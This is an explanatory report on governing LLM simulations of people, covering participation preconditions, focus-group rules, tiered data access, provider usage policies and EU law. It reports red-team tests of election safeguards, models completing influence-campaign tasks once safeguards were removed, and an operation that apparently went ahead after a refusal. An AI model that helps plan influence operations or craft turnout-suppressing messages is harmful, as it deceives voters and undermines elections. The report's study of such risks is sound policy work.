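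Under the proposal, universities could write the veto into their contracts, and funders could make it a condition of their grants. An institution that adopted it alone could lose funding and partnerships to less careful competitors, so Sahoo and colleagues also want professional communities to adopt binding rules. Decisions would be collective and open to appeal, and researchers who refused to take part in harmful work would have protection from retaliation. On committees that oversee surveillance systems, civil rights advocates and members of the surveilled communities would have as much power as the technical experts.

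Sahoo and colleagues cite ethics boards as a precedent. US boards can reject a study, but they use that power to protect participants and are supposed to ignore the long-range effects that the new committees would have to judge. The precedent shows that universities can accept a binding decision about research, but not that a committee can predict how a buyer will use a simulator.

Choosing the committee's members would also be difficult. Immigrants' organisations could help judge a simulation of immigrants, although they might disagree about whether its benefits were worth the risk. No organisation represents undecided voters. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the process. A government that wanted more deportations might then use the veto to block a study of support programmes while approving a simulation of enforcement operations.

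The proposed veto would cover transfer but not publication, a distinction that is also hard to apply to simulation software. Researchers often publish their code, and anyone who downloads a working simulator has received the tool. A police force could therefore avoid the veto by downloading the public version, unless the committee could stop the code's release, in which case the veto would restrict publication too.

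## Conditions for using simulations in policy and politics

Some researchers propose conditions on when a simulation may inform a decision, instead of a veto on transferring research. Research and publication would stay open. The conditions would apply to the developers and to the agency, city council or political party that relies on the result.

### Participation and accountability

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations that inform consequential policy decisions.

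The first condition is that policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical findings. Luo and colleagues argue that more data cannot make these simulations neutral, because the historical records used to check them are partly a product of discriminatory policy. For example, if police have patrolled one neighbourhood more heavily than others, its arrest records make its residents look more criminal, and a simulation that reproduces those records will seem accurate. Once the simulation's forecast enters the official record, developers may calibrate later models against it.

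Before a simulation of this kind plays a significant role in policy, its developers would have to calibrate it on data gathered with the community, check its results against what members report about their own lives, and disclose which differences between people it cannot capture. If they can't do this for some groups, they should limit the simulation to the others, and the policy record should state prominently which groups it leaves out.

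The second precondition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Members of the community would help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model, since asking them to comment on a finished simulation would not be enough. They would later help validate the model, and it would be judged to have failed if its output did not match their reports. Before the results informed a recommendation, they would receive a plain-language account and a formal chance to contest the interpretation. Luo and colleagues also worry that a simulation can make a political dispute, such as who should bear the cost of a policy, look like a technical question for modellers to settle.

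The rule about mismatches is too strict if taken literally. People can misjudge how they would behave, and members of one community can disagree. A simulation that always had to match what people say about themselves could never reveal that they were wrong, so a mismatch is better treated as a reason to investigate.

The third condition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned and validated the simulation and who chose its scenarios. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the people affected need a formal way to challenge the simulation and its use. US discrimination law offers remedies when a policy disproportionately burdens a protected group, but only if someone can trace the policy to a decision by an identifiable person or body. If a modelling team's unrecorded choices determined who bore the burden, the people harmed may have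 no such decision to challenge.

To make this information available, Luo and colleagues want developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports", partly modelled on the "model cards" that describe an AI model's performance. A report would answer these questions:

- Who built the simulation, how did they build it, and whom did they consult?
- How did they validate it, and why was that enough to show that it represents the population accurately?
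- Who should interpret the results, and how should people use them?
- Where has anyone used the simulation, and what succeeded or failed?

Developers would update the report with each new use. If a team built a simulator to plan support for immigrants and an enforcement agency later adopted it, the report should record the change. Such updates are possible only if the developers learn about the new use and are willing to disclose it.

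### Matching the simulation to the decision and the claim

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, which typically bring six to ten people together to discuss a topic. The rules depend on the purpose of the simulated group, the risk of acting on a wrong result, and how firmly the simulation is based on data from real people.

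The rules require a party to use real people, whatever the risk, if it wants to learn how voters make sense of an issue by talking about it. Simulated participants are too agreeable and too alike, and they tend to drift away from their personas during a discussion. Novelli, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), adds that the missing outliers matter because they can shift other people's opinions.

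If the party only wants to compare options it already has, a simulation can help. The requirements then rise with the risk:

| Use of the result | Examples | Minimum basis for the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning | Brainstorming, rough shortlists | Personas invented in a prompt, or personas built from voter data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas built from voter data, preferably corrected with input from real people |
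| High-stakes decisions | Paid advertising, voter targeting | Correction with input from real people, then live testing before deployment |

In a hypothetical example, a party tests three messages on simulated swing voters, who prefer message A but doubt its credibility. Real focus groups raise different doubts about A and respond more strongly to B. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, and finds that cost is a weak point. It then revises the message and tests it on real people before buying advertisements. The example explains the procedure but is not evidence that it works. The simulated attacks are dual-use, because an opponent who ran the same test would learn where to attack.

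Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. They recommend having different teams commission and interpret a simulation, and allowing internal critics to demand a human focus group. High-stakes uses would need an external audit. Parties would have to keep running human focus groups, because staff who rely on simulations can lose the skill of interpreting real conversations.

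*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* concentrates on what researchers may claim, and distinguishes claims about a general pattern in a group, a precise figure for the group, and the behaviour of an individual agent. If simulated people match real ones on average but vary too little, the general pattern may hold, but researchers should treat precise figures with caution, and an individual agent's decisions mean little. If the average is also wrong, the simulation may be unusable.

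The paper suggests asking whether a question could still be answered if every agent behaved like the average person. If not, current LLM simulations may be unsuitable for it. Questions about tipping points, influential minorities and differences between subgroups all fail this test.

Researchers often skip the checks that such questions need. Of 21 influential or prominently published studies that the paper reviews, 14 compared their results with human data or earlier findings. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked how much the agents varied. Most of the 21 studies limited their claims to general patterns, but a mayor who reads a summary may be less careful.

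### A city simulates its residents

A city that wants to allow affordable apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses might simulate how residents would react. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, tested whether language models can simulate such reactions. They used a survey experiment in which 843 US adults rated, on a four-point scale, their support for affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. Moving the project closer reduced homeowners' support by 0.285 points more than renters'.

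Of eight open-weight models, only Qwen 2.5 14B met the researchers' standard for a match, with an effect of 0.242 points. The standard allowed a margin of 0.20 points in either direction, which is generous when the target effect is only 0.285.

The model also made serious errors despite the match. It understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents. Within a typical group, its answers had only about a tenth of the variance of the real ones. The difference between owners and renters shifted by 0.367 points, more than the effect itself, when the survey asked about a different distance first. All eight models were small, so leading models may do better.

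Simulated answers that vary too little could mislead the city. Two neighbourhoods could both average 2.5 on the four-point scale, even if residents split evenly between 2 and 3 in the first and between 1 and 4 in the second. A simulation that clusters everyone near the average would make the second neighbourhood look like the first and miss the half that strongly opposes the project.

Novelli and colleagues wrote their rules for political parties, but a city could apply the same reasoning. The table shows what each framework would imply for four of the city's questions.

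| The city's question | Luo and colleagues | Novelli and colleagues | *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does support fall when a project is closer to home? | Residents help design and check the simulation | Simulate to explore, then test with residents before a major decision | Claim a general pattern if the average matches real answers |
| What share of renters would support the project? | Renters take part and can contest the result | Check with real renters before a major decision | Give a figure only after checking variation as well as the average |
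| Why do residents distrust the plan? | Residents help interpret the results | Hold real discussions | Use the simulation to suggest hypotheses |
| Which individuals will object? | Participation and accountability still apply | Strong privacy safeguards, and real evidence before acting | Do not rely on individual predictions |

None of the three frameworks would support choosing a site from simulated answers alone. They differ most over an accurate simulation that residents had no part in. It could satisfy *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, which is about evidence, but would fail the participation precondition. A simulation that residents helped design could still predict badly.

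*Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project close to that second case. The researchers interviewed 92 residents of an urban community in Mandarin for about two hours each, with their written consent. They developed 50 questions with the local residential committee, on subjects such as parking and who should pay for a new elevator. The best commercial or open model matched 49.7% of a resident's answers to questions it had not seen, and a smaller model that the researchers trained matched 51.6%.

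Chen and colleagues want local officials to know "exactly which individuals will react in which ways", because one strong objector can turn neighbours against a policy. At this accuracy, officials would often identify the wrong person. Even a correct prediction is dual-use, since an official could visit the objector to offer a compromise or to apply pressure. The residents' consent does not determine which the official does. Chen and colleagues say the simulator should help officials ask residents better questions, without replacing residents' participation.

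In the housing case, the people who would move into the new apartments may not live in the neighbourhood yet. If only current residents help design the simulation, it may measure falling property values and leave out the benefits to future tenants. The city could recruit some participants from a waiting list for affordable housing.

### Error and misuse

Most of these conditions protect more against wrong results than against harmful uses of correct ones. Novelli and colleagues define risk by the consequences of a misleading simulation. A correct forecast of which message would discourage renters from voting poses little risk by that definition.

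They therefore prohibit three uses, however accurate the simulation is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, tuning messages to suppress turnout among targeted groups, and refining disinformation. The first would be hard to apply to simulations of undecided voters, who belong to no party's base.

Luo and colleagues deal with misuse more directly by requiring a record of who used the simulation and a way to challenge those users. But immigrants who help correct a model also improve it for an enforcement agency. To protect themselves, they would need a say in who may use the finished model as well as in its design.

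### Whether large populations can participate

A city of a million people cannot invite everyone to help design a simulation, and Luo and colleagues do not specify how many participants are enough. A randomly selected panel is one option, though it could miss small groups. Chen and colleagues found that their model predicted other residents' answers best (56.2%) after training on 30 people. This suggests that a model can learn useful patterns from a few dozen interviews, but it doesn't authorise those 30 people to speak for their neighbours.

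Ordinary consultation has similar problems. *Agent City Hall*, a project by Chance Jiajie Li at the MIT Media Lab, simulates residents, developers and policymakers debating housing. Li points out that public hearings favour people with time or strong opinions, and that many seats stay empty. A simulation might suggest concerns that nobody raised at a hearing, but residents who stayed at home still don't have a say when an agent speaks for them, and they may never learn what it said. The city could use the simulation to work out whose views are missing, then recruit those people.

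eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) notes that there is no shared standard for when a simulated public is "representative enough". The article argues that simulations must not replace public consultation required by law. Even an accurate prediction gives residents no power over the decision. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she also fears a feedback effect, in which leaders learn what the public supposedly thinks from AI and then repeat it to the public.

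Some people cannot safely help validate a simulation. Undocumented immigrants, for example, may have to reveal where they work or seek medical care. An organisation they trust could take part on their behalf, although its priorities may differ from theirs.

### Users who ignore the conditions

Voluntary conditions only constrain people who choose to follow them. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that their prohibitions are "not self-enforcing", but say that stating them gives people a standard for holding parties to account.

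Luo and colleagues reply that even voluntary guidelines work better while the field is small. They expect governments to adopt LLM simulations slowly, because policymaking depends on trust and politicians fear blame for decisions that voters can trace to them. In a poll they cite, only 26% of US voters viewed AI positively. A prominent failure could also damage the whole field, as the Three Mile Island accident reduced support for nuclear power. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on norms now, before competition or political pressure makes harmful practices standard.

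This is a good argument for starting early, especially among university researchers and public agencies that depend on their reputations, but a weaker one for expecting the norms to last. In December 2025, eWEEK already described governments as increasingly turning to AI to predict public reactions, including to zoning reforms. Low costs may also bring in many more users. Chen and colleagues spent 0.41 yuan, a few US cents, to run their trained model through its whole evaluation. And a politician who fears blame might hide using a simulation instead of meeting the conditions.

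Preconditions work through official records, public objections and courts, so they do not help against covert or authoritarian users. A security service that plans raids in secret produces no public record to challenge, and an authoritarian government can stage participation by choosing which residents take part. Stopping such users would require denying them the simulator or the data it needs.

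## Limits on access: tiered release, provider rules and law

The researchers who build a simulation can limit access first, by refusing to share it. The companies whose language models most simulations depend on can then restrict the use of those models, and governments can make some uses illegal for everyone. All three have trouble restricting a user who downloads a language model, runs it on private computers and supplies their own data.

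### What researchers withhold

Tiered access gives users different levels of access to a model or dataset, according to risk and vetting. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the first version of their interview study, Park, Zou and colleagues planned two tiers of access to simulated copies of 1,052 US adults. Anyone would be able to see combined answers to a fixed set of questions. Researchers who passed a review would be able to get individual answers to new questions, subject to usage audits and a ban on commercial use. The plan borrowed from genome banks, whose records can also identify people after their names are removed.

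The current version of the study divides the material more cautiously:

| Material | Who can get it |
|---|---|
| Code, questionnaires and group results | Anyone |
| Each participant's survey answers, without names, and the simulations' answers to the same questions | Academic researchers who apply |
| Interviews, and the simulations built from them | No public release |

The interviews are the most sensitive part because they contain people's life stories. Park and colleagues replaced names with pseudonyms but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that later models might infer more about them. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask to have their data removed, but the researchers could not fully honour such a request if strangers had already downloaded the transcripts.

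These tiers stop someone who wants to question a copy of a particular participant, or a company that wants a ready-made panel of simulated Americans. But someone could still build a new panel, because the code for the AI interviewer is public. Paying 1,052 people the $60 that participants received for the interview and first surveys would cost about $63,000, plus recruitment. The restrictions mainly protect the people who gave the interviews, and do little for other voters if a campaign can interview a similar sample.

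In the stance-simulation study of June 2026, Zhang and colleagues rewrote Reddit conversations to shift simulated opinions. To limit the misuse they had warned of, they released no component optimised for persuasion "beyond the auditing pipeline itself". Under that exception, they published the code and the prompts for every rewriting strategy, including the one that adds arguments in favour of the topic. A user would still have to find out whether the rewritten messages change real people's opinions.

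Zhang and colleagues argue that publication helps prevent misuse by showing when simulated opinions are easy to manipulate. Withholding the pipeline would have made that finding harder to check, a complaint Rothschild and colleagues made about Westwood's unreleased survey agent. Giving vetted researchers access, as Park and colleagues do with individual survey answers, allows some checking without a public release but requires someone to vet them.

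### What model providers forbid

When a simulation runs on a company's servers, the company can set rules, look for misuse and close accounts. Two of the largest providers revised their rules in autumn 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks such changes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on 20 November.

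| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Messages for a candidate or party | Allowed unless deceptive | Banned at scale; help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver is allowed |
| Deciding which voter gets which message | No specific ban | Banned |
| Testing messages on synthetic voters | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Fake personas that mislead the public | Banned, as is building tools for them | Banned |
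| Judging individuals by their behaviour | Scores for trustworthiness or social behaviour banned without notice or consent | Classification by social behaviour or personal traits banned |
| Discouraging people from voting | Banned if it uses deception or intimidation | Banned |

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* replaced a broad ban on campaign content with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on voter targeting, to allow legitimate political discussion and research. The current policy does not mention voter targeting by name, but it prohibits products that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's decisions, and it restricts compiling personal profiles for other prohibited uses.

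OpenAI's ban is wider and applies to all users, including those with no official link to a campaign. The company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows a campaign to summarise polls, analyse trends and brainstorm slogans, but prohibits messages tailored to individuals or groups of voters, even if a person reviews each one before sending it. OpenAI also refuses political advertisements on its own platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

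A campaign that tests a slogan on a simulated retired teacher is doing something close to the brainstorming that OpenAI allows. It breaks OpenAI's rules if it then uses the model to adapt the slogan for retired teachers and send it to them. The rules are therefore clearer about producing and distributing messages than about choosing them, even though simulations help campaigns choose messages.

The campaign ban is also limited to candidates, parties and ballot measures, so it would not cover the anti-vaccination campaigner in the earlier example. Anthropic's ban on false or misleading health information might apply. However, the most discouraging message on the list could be a true but unrepresentative story about a side effect, and reviewers could disagree about whether it was misleading.

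*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison for Google's rules, analysing five providers' terms as of November 2025. Google prohibited misleading impersonation and fake personas, passing off AI content as human work, and tracking people without their consent. Its rules on misinformation and on undermining democratic processes were short and broad, and users had to work out which of several Google documents applied to them. The terms of DeepSeek and xAI had no specific rules on either subject.

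### Enforcement and exceptions

Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for signs of violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. It can warn users or slow or end their access. OpenAI also investigates covert influence operations and closes accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes banned accounts that had produced political comments and cartoons and had also sought help designing systems to monitor social media.

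A ban of this kind usually comes after the user has already obtained something from the model. A refusal can come sooner, but it does not always stop an operation. The campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it.

Governments can obtain exceptions. Anthropic may negotiate different limits with some government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses case by case, and its principles for such partnerships prohibit mass domestic surveillance. An individual review could be stricter than a general rule, but it also gives a state agency, which may have great power over the people it simulates, a formal way to request permission that an ordinary user would seldom get.

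### How well the safeguards work in tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports two tests of whether the company's models follow its election rules. The first used 300 harmful requests, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. A model could fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a legitimate one. The second used simulated conversations that imitated the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation.

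| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate responses to 600 requests | 100% | 99.8% |
| Appropriate responses in influence-operation conversations | 94% | 90% |

The longer conversations were harder, and they are closer to how the operators in Anthropic's threat reports worked. A failure rate of 6% to 10% matters more when an operator keeps trying than when someone tries once. Anthropic adds monitoring when it deploys the models, so the rate in use may be lower.

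The scores also depend on which requests the company counts as legitimate. Anthropic's legitimate requests included creating campaign content, some of which OpenAI's rules would forbid. Neither test, as Anthropic describes them, measured how a model responds when someone asks it to play a voter and rate a list of messages. Such a request may look harmless even when its purpose is harmful.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When the company removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic says the models would still have needed substantial human direction.

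The difference between the two conditions shows that safeguards were mainly what stopped these two models. They could carry out many of the steps but refused, whereas weaker models failed because they lacked the ability. An operator using a similarly capable model without those safeguards would face fewer obstacles.

### OpenAI's change to its treatment of persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company assesses severe risks from new models before release. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower in every category. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o as medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin.

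In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks. The revised framework focuses on risks of severe harm, defined as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Since then, a high score for persuasion has not been enough to delay a release under the framework. A reasonable argument for the change is that health departments and propagandists both benefit from the ability to write convincing messages, so limiting that ability would affect both, while a usage rule can treat them differently. But a usage rule can be enforced only if someone notices the violation, whereas a limit applied before release does not depend on recognising each bad user.

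Neither version of the framework would have resolved the risk from simulated audiences. The persuasion category covered a model's power to change people's beliefs or actions, but a model that writes mediocre messages could still be good at predicting which of a hundred human-written ones would work.

### When the rules catch ordinary social science

Davidson and colleagues found that provider terms also create uncertainty for legitimate research. OpenAI's terms restrict classifying individuals by social behaviour or personal traits, and such classification is a large part of computational social science. Anthropic's terms prohibit systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Rules against impersonation could affect psychologists who compare human and AI responses, and rules against deception could affect experiments in which participants learn the true purpose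 only afterwards. Davidson and colleagues also note that researchers may need to create fake personas for experiments.

It is unclear which simulations OpenAI's rules allow. In their stance-simulation study, Zhang and colleagues used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to infer what individual Reddit users thought. Read literally, the company's ban on profiling people by their social behaviour might cover this, even though the study removed the users' names and reported only group results. The ban might also cover simulations of consenting participants, because OpenAI lists this kind of classification among things users may "never" do and makes no general exception for consent, although it can grant exceptions to specific partners.

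Providers also restrict training on their models' output. Anthropic requires permission before anyone uses its models' output to train another model, and OpenAI prohibits using its output to train substitutes for its own models or services. A research team that wanted to train a smaller, cheaper simulator on a large model's simulated answers would have to check both sets of terms. These rules could also slow the transfer of simulation abilities from monitored models to unmonitored ones.

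Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research with ethical oversight. Their study compared documents and did not interview researchers or count blocked projects, so it shows that the terms are unclear but not how much research this has prevented. The addendum would rely on ethics boards, which generally do not judge what others could do with the results.

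Tiered access is another option. Anthropic already lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for access with adjusted safeguards, but its policy lists no such programme for social science. Without one, unclear terms are likely to deter universities, whose lawyers read them, more than propagandists who don't intend to comply.

### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Laws can apply to people who have no contract with a model provider, and can impose heavier penalties than closing an account. The EU's AI Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, and some systems elsewhere whose output is used in the EU. Its bans on the most harmful practices have applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

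The Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they substantially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation.

An AI swarm that frightened people with invented dangers could meet these conditions. A simulator that ranked messages in private would be a harder case. Even if a person wrote and posted the message, a regulator would have to show that the AI system itself used the manipulative technique, and then connect it to significant harm. Ordinary persuasion is lawful, and the small average effects in most persuasion experiments would make the harm difficult to prove.

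The ban on social scoring applies when someone evaluates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated context. A city could break this rule if it simulated its residents and denied services to those whose simulated copies were uncooperative. Forecasting how a whole neighbourhood would react to a new building would not break it, because nobody is scored or treated badly as a result.

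The Act also forbids predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. That might restrict some police simulations, but predicting who will join a peaceful protest could fall outside the ban, because peaceful protest is not usually a crime. More importantly, the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A simulation that a security service uses to rehearse its response to unrest might therefore be exempt.

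The Act classes systems intended to influence an election or people's voting behaviour as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The category excludes tools that only help to organise a campaign, if voters are not directly exposed to their output. It is unclear where simulated voters used to test slogans belong, since real voters see the winning slogan but not the simulation. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, which would not affect the Act's bans.

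### The exemption for research

The AI Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university can therefore build a voter simulator to study polarisation without meeting the Act's requirements. The exemption would end if the university sold the same simulator to a political party.

The word "solely" makes the exemption depend on purpose, which is difficult to apply to a dual-use tool. If a team publishes its simulator for research and a campaign downloads it, the team may have stayed within the exemption. The campaign would have to comply with any rules that cover its own use, but by then the tool would already have spread. A separate exemption for testing systems before they reach the market excludes tests in real-world conditions, so a developer could not rely on it to try out persuasive agents on an unsuspecting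 public.

### Political advertising and personal data

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and information about who paid for them. Online advertisers may target people using personal data only if they collected it from those people and obtained their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. They may not use profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU face further restrictions.

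These rules would stop a party from matching its simulated audiences to real voters using data bought from a broker, but not from testing a hundred slogans on invented personas and showing the winner to everyone. Advertisers must disclose how they targeted an advertisement, including any use of AI, but not how they chose its wording. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by no longer carrying political advertisements in the EU. Their withdrawal removed one means of distribution but may have made ordinary posts more attractive to campaigns.

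The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters most for simulations of real people. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including incorrect inferences. A persona built from an activist's posts is therefore personal data, and so are the opinions a model attributes to the activist. Political opinions have extra protection, so an organisation needs a specific justification to process them, such as explicit consent, research under suitable safeguards, or the person having clearly made the information public.

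Researchers thus have less freedom to use public posts under the GDPR than under the US rules on human subjects, which exempt research that only reuses public information. Even if an activist posted an opinion openly, a European research team needs a legal basis for using it, must generally tell the activist unless that would take disproportionate effort, and must consider any objection. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it.

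EU data protection law protects groups least. A simulation that uses only invented personas and published statistics may contain no personal data, yet it could help someone find the message most likely to keep an ethnic minority from voting. Police forces follow a separate EU directive when they investigate or prevent crime, and national security lies outside EU data protection law. European fines are also unlikely to deter foreign intelligence services.

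OpenAI's election announcement states that the company supports a US bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Such a law would apply to a fake video but not to the private test a campaign used to choose the script.

### Models that no provider can monitor

Open-weight models are the main limit on all these controls. The developer can attach a licence that forbids manipulation, but cannot see prompts, close accounts or take back downloaded copies, so its usage policy has little force.

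This matters more because an open-weight model gave the most accurate survey answers in the study by Park and colleagues, after training on other participants' answers to the same questions. The result shows that users with good data don't need a monitored model for accurate simulation. It doesn't show that a downloaded model can predict reactions to any topic, since someone testing a new rumour would not have a thousand real answers to train on unless they ran a survey first.

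Provider rules still stop some people. A small group without technical staff may depend on a commercial service, and a consultancy with a public reputation may not want to lose its account. The rules are much less of an obstacle for a state agency with its own engineers and computers. OpenAI's report on China's "cyber special operations" described such an organisation using locally run models.

The AI Act exempts some free and open-source systems from some duties, but its bans on manipulation and social scoring still apply. A European party that broke these bans with an open-weight model would be as liable as one that used a commercial service. The violation would be hard to detect, however, because there would be no provider to report suspicious activity. A regulator would depend on a whistleblower, seized records or traces of the campaign on public platforms.

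Before release, developers can withhold a model's weights or train the model to decline certain requests. Either decision affects every use of the model, and developers cannot reverse it for copies that people already have. Restrictions on data can be more precise. Stanford can keep the interviews from a campaign whichever language model the campaign uses, and the GDPR can prevent a company from selling the campaign profiles of real voters. Neither restriction affects a government that already holds its citizens' police files, household records and private messages.

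## Whether sensitive simulation research should be restricted

Limits on access also burden honest researchers, who disagree about whether the limits are worth imposing. The 2018 Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI contains principles that support both sides. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that one principle favours restricting access when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety, while under another, AI research should remain "open and accessible to all".

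*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA and the 2011 dispute over H5N1 bird flu experiments as precedents from biology for limiting what scientists share when the danger is severe. It suggests that unconditional openness may no longer be viable for some risks, and favours giving trusted institutions access to sensitive systems through a monitored service.

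The case for treating simulations of people in a similar way rests on five premises:

1. The research gives malicious users real uplift.
2. Some of them would use it and have no good substitute.
3. Restricting it would delay them.
4. The benefits lost are smaller than the harm avoided.
5. The people who decide what to restrict are competent and have a legitimate claim to decide.

Someone could accept the first four and still oppose a restriction because of who would run it.

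### Uplift and the meaning of "sensitive"

People who build these simulations often say that the results reveal little about real people. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated influence campaign on 100,000 artificial civilians and states that its results "do not estimate real-world persuasion". If the researchers can't tell whether a campaign would work outside the simulation, a propagandist can't either. But someone choosing between drafts needs only a rough ranking, and the evidence on survey experiments suggests that models can often provide one. The premise that simulations provide uplift is therefore fairly strong for screening messages and weak for forecasting how a whole society would react.

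A rule against "sensitive" simulations would cover too much if it defined them by subject. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* compares a plain reminder to vote with a message showing which of a user's contacts intend to vote. It also traces how the messages affect friends who never received them. A ban on simulating voter turnout would stop research on raising turnout as well as lowering it, along with much ordinary political science.

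It makes more sense to judge each part of a project separately. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists what AI researchers can release: basic results, detailed results, code, datasets, trained models and easy-to-use tools. A highly skilled attacker could rebuild the code from a detailed paper, while a less skilled one would need the code itself. The most sensitive part of a turnout study would be a finished tool loaded with profiles of real voters. The finding that people respond to their friends' intentions would be much less useful to an attacker on its own.

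### Who lacks a substitute

Researchers often defend publication by arguing that attackers can already get what they need, and there is some evidence for this. Nasim, Gilani and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Influence Dynamics with LLM Agents*, announced that their simulator of competing influences in a social network would be openly available and usable without extensive coding expertise. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), which measures how public posts can manipulate AI search tools, justifies publication partly on the grounds that companies already sell related services.

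The same argument arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this reasoning focuses on the most capable attackers. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For simulations, a small political consultancy with one programmer might be in this zone, while a state agency with its own engineers and police records probably would not be.

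Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing, because every team could say so. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". This is a good test for a new kind of tool. They would also disregard what has already been published, which is less convincing because withholding a simulator protects very few people once anyone can download a comparable one.

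### Whom restriction delays

An attacker without a substitute today may find one later. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this process for AI models whose developers could either withhold the weights or let everyone download them. Each group obtains an adequate substitute at some rate λ per year, for example by building one, stealing one or using a competitor's release. If the developer withholds the model, a group's chance of having a substitute after t years is

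1 − e^(−λt)

Immediate release raises that chance to 1, an increase of e^(−λt). The table applies this formula to Commey's illustrative rates over one year.

| Group | Rate λ | Chance of a substitute if the model is withheld | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders spread across many organisations | 0.70 | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunists with few resources | About 0 | About 0% | About 100 points |

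At these rates, withholding the model hinders defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. Commey proves that this happens whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. But withholding also stops nearly all the opportunists, and the harm they would do could outweigh the loss to defenders. The rates are assumed, and nobody has measured them for simulators of people.

The model still helps show what a restriction could achieve. Withholding a voter simulator would mainly stop small groups without technical staff. It would do much less to stop a security service, which could cause more serious harm.

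A team cannot recall published copies, so starting with narrow access and widening it later is safer, provided someone revisits the decision. Commey recommends recording in advance what would prompt a review, such as a comparable foreign release or a large fall in running costs.

### What openness protects

A simulation that outsiders cannot examine is harder to validate. Münker and colleagues argue that researchers need reproducible experiments and a way to measure realism before they can draw sound conclusions from simulated social networks. Social scientists disagree about how much reproducibility to give up for safety, as in the dispute over Westwood's unreleased survey agent. Giving access to some vetted specialists would let them look for errors, but the people being simulated might still be unable to.

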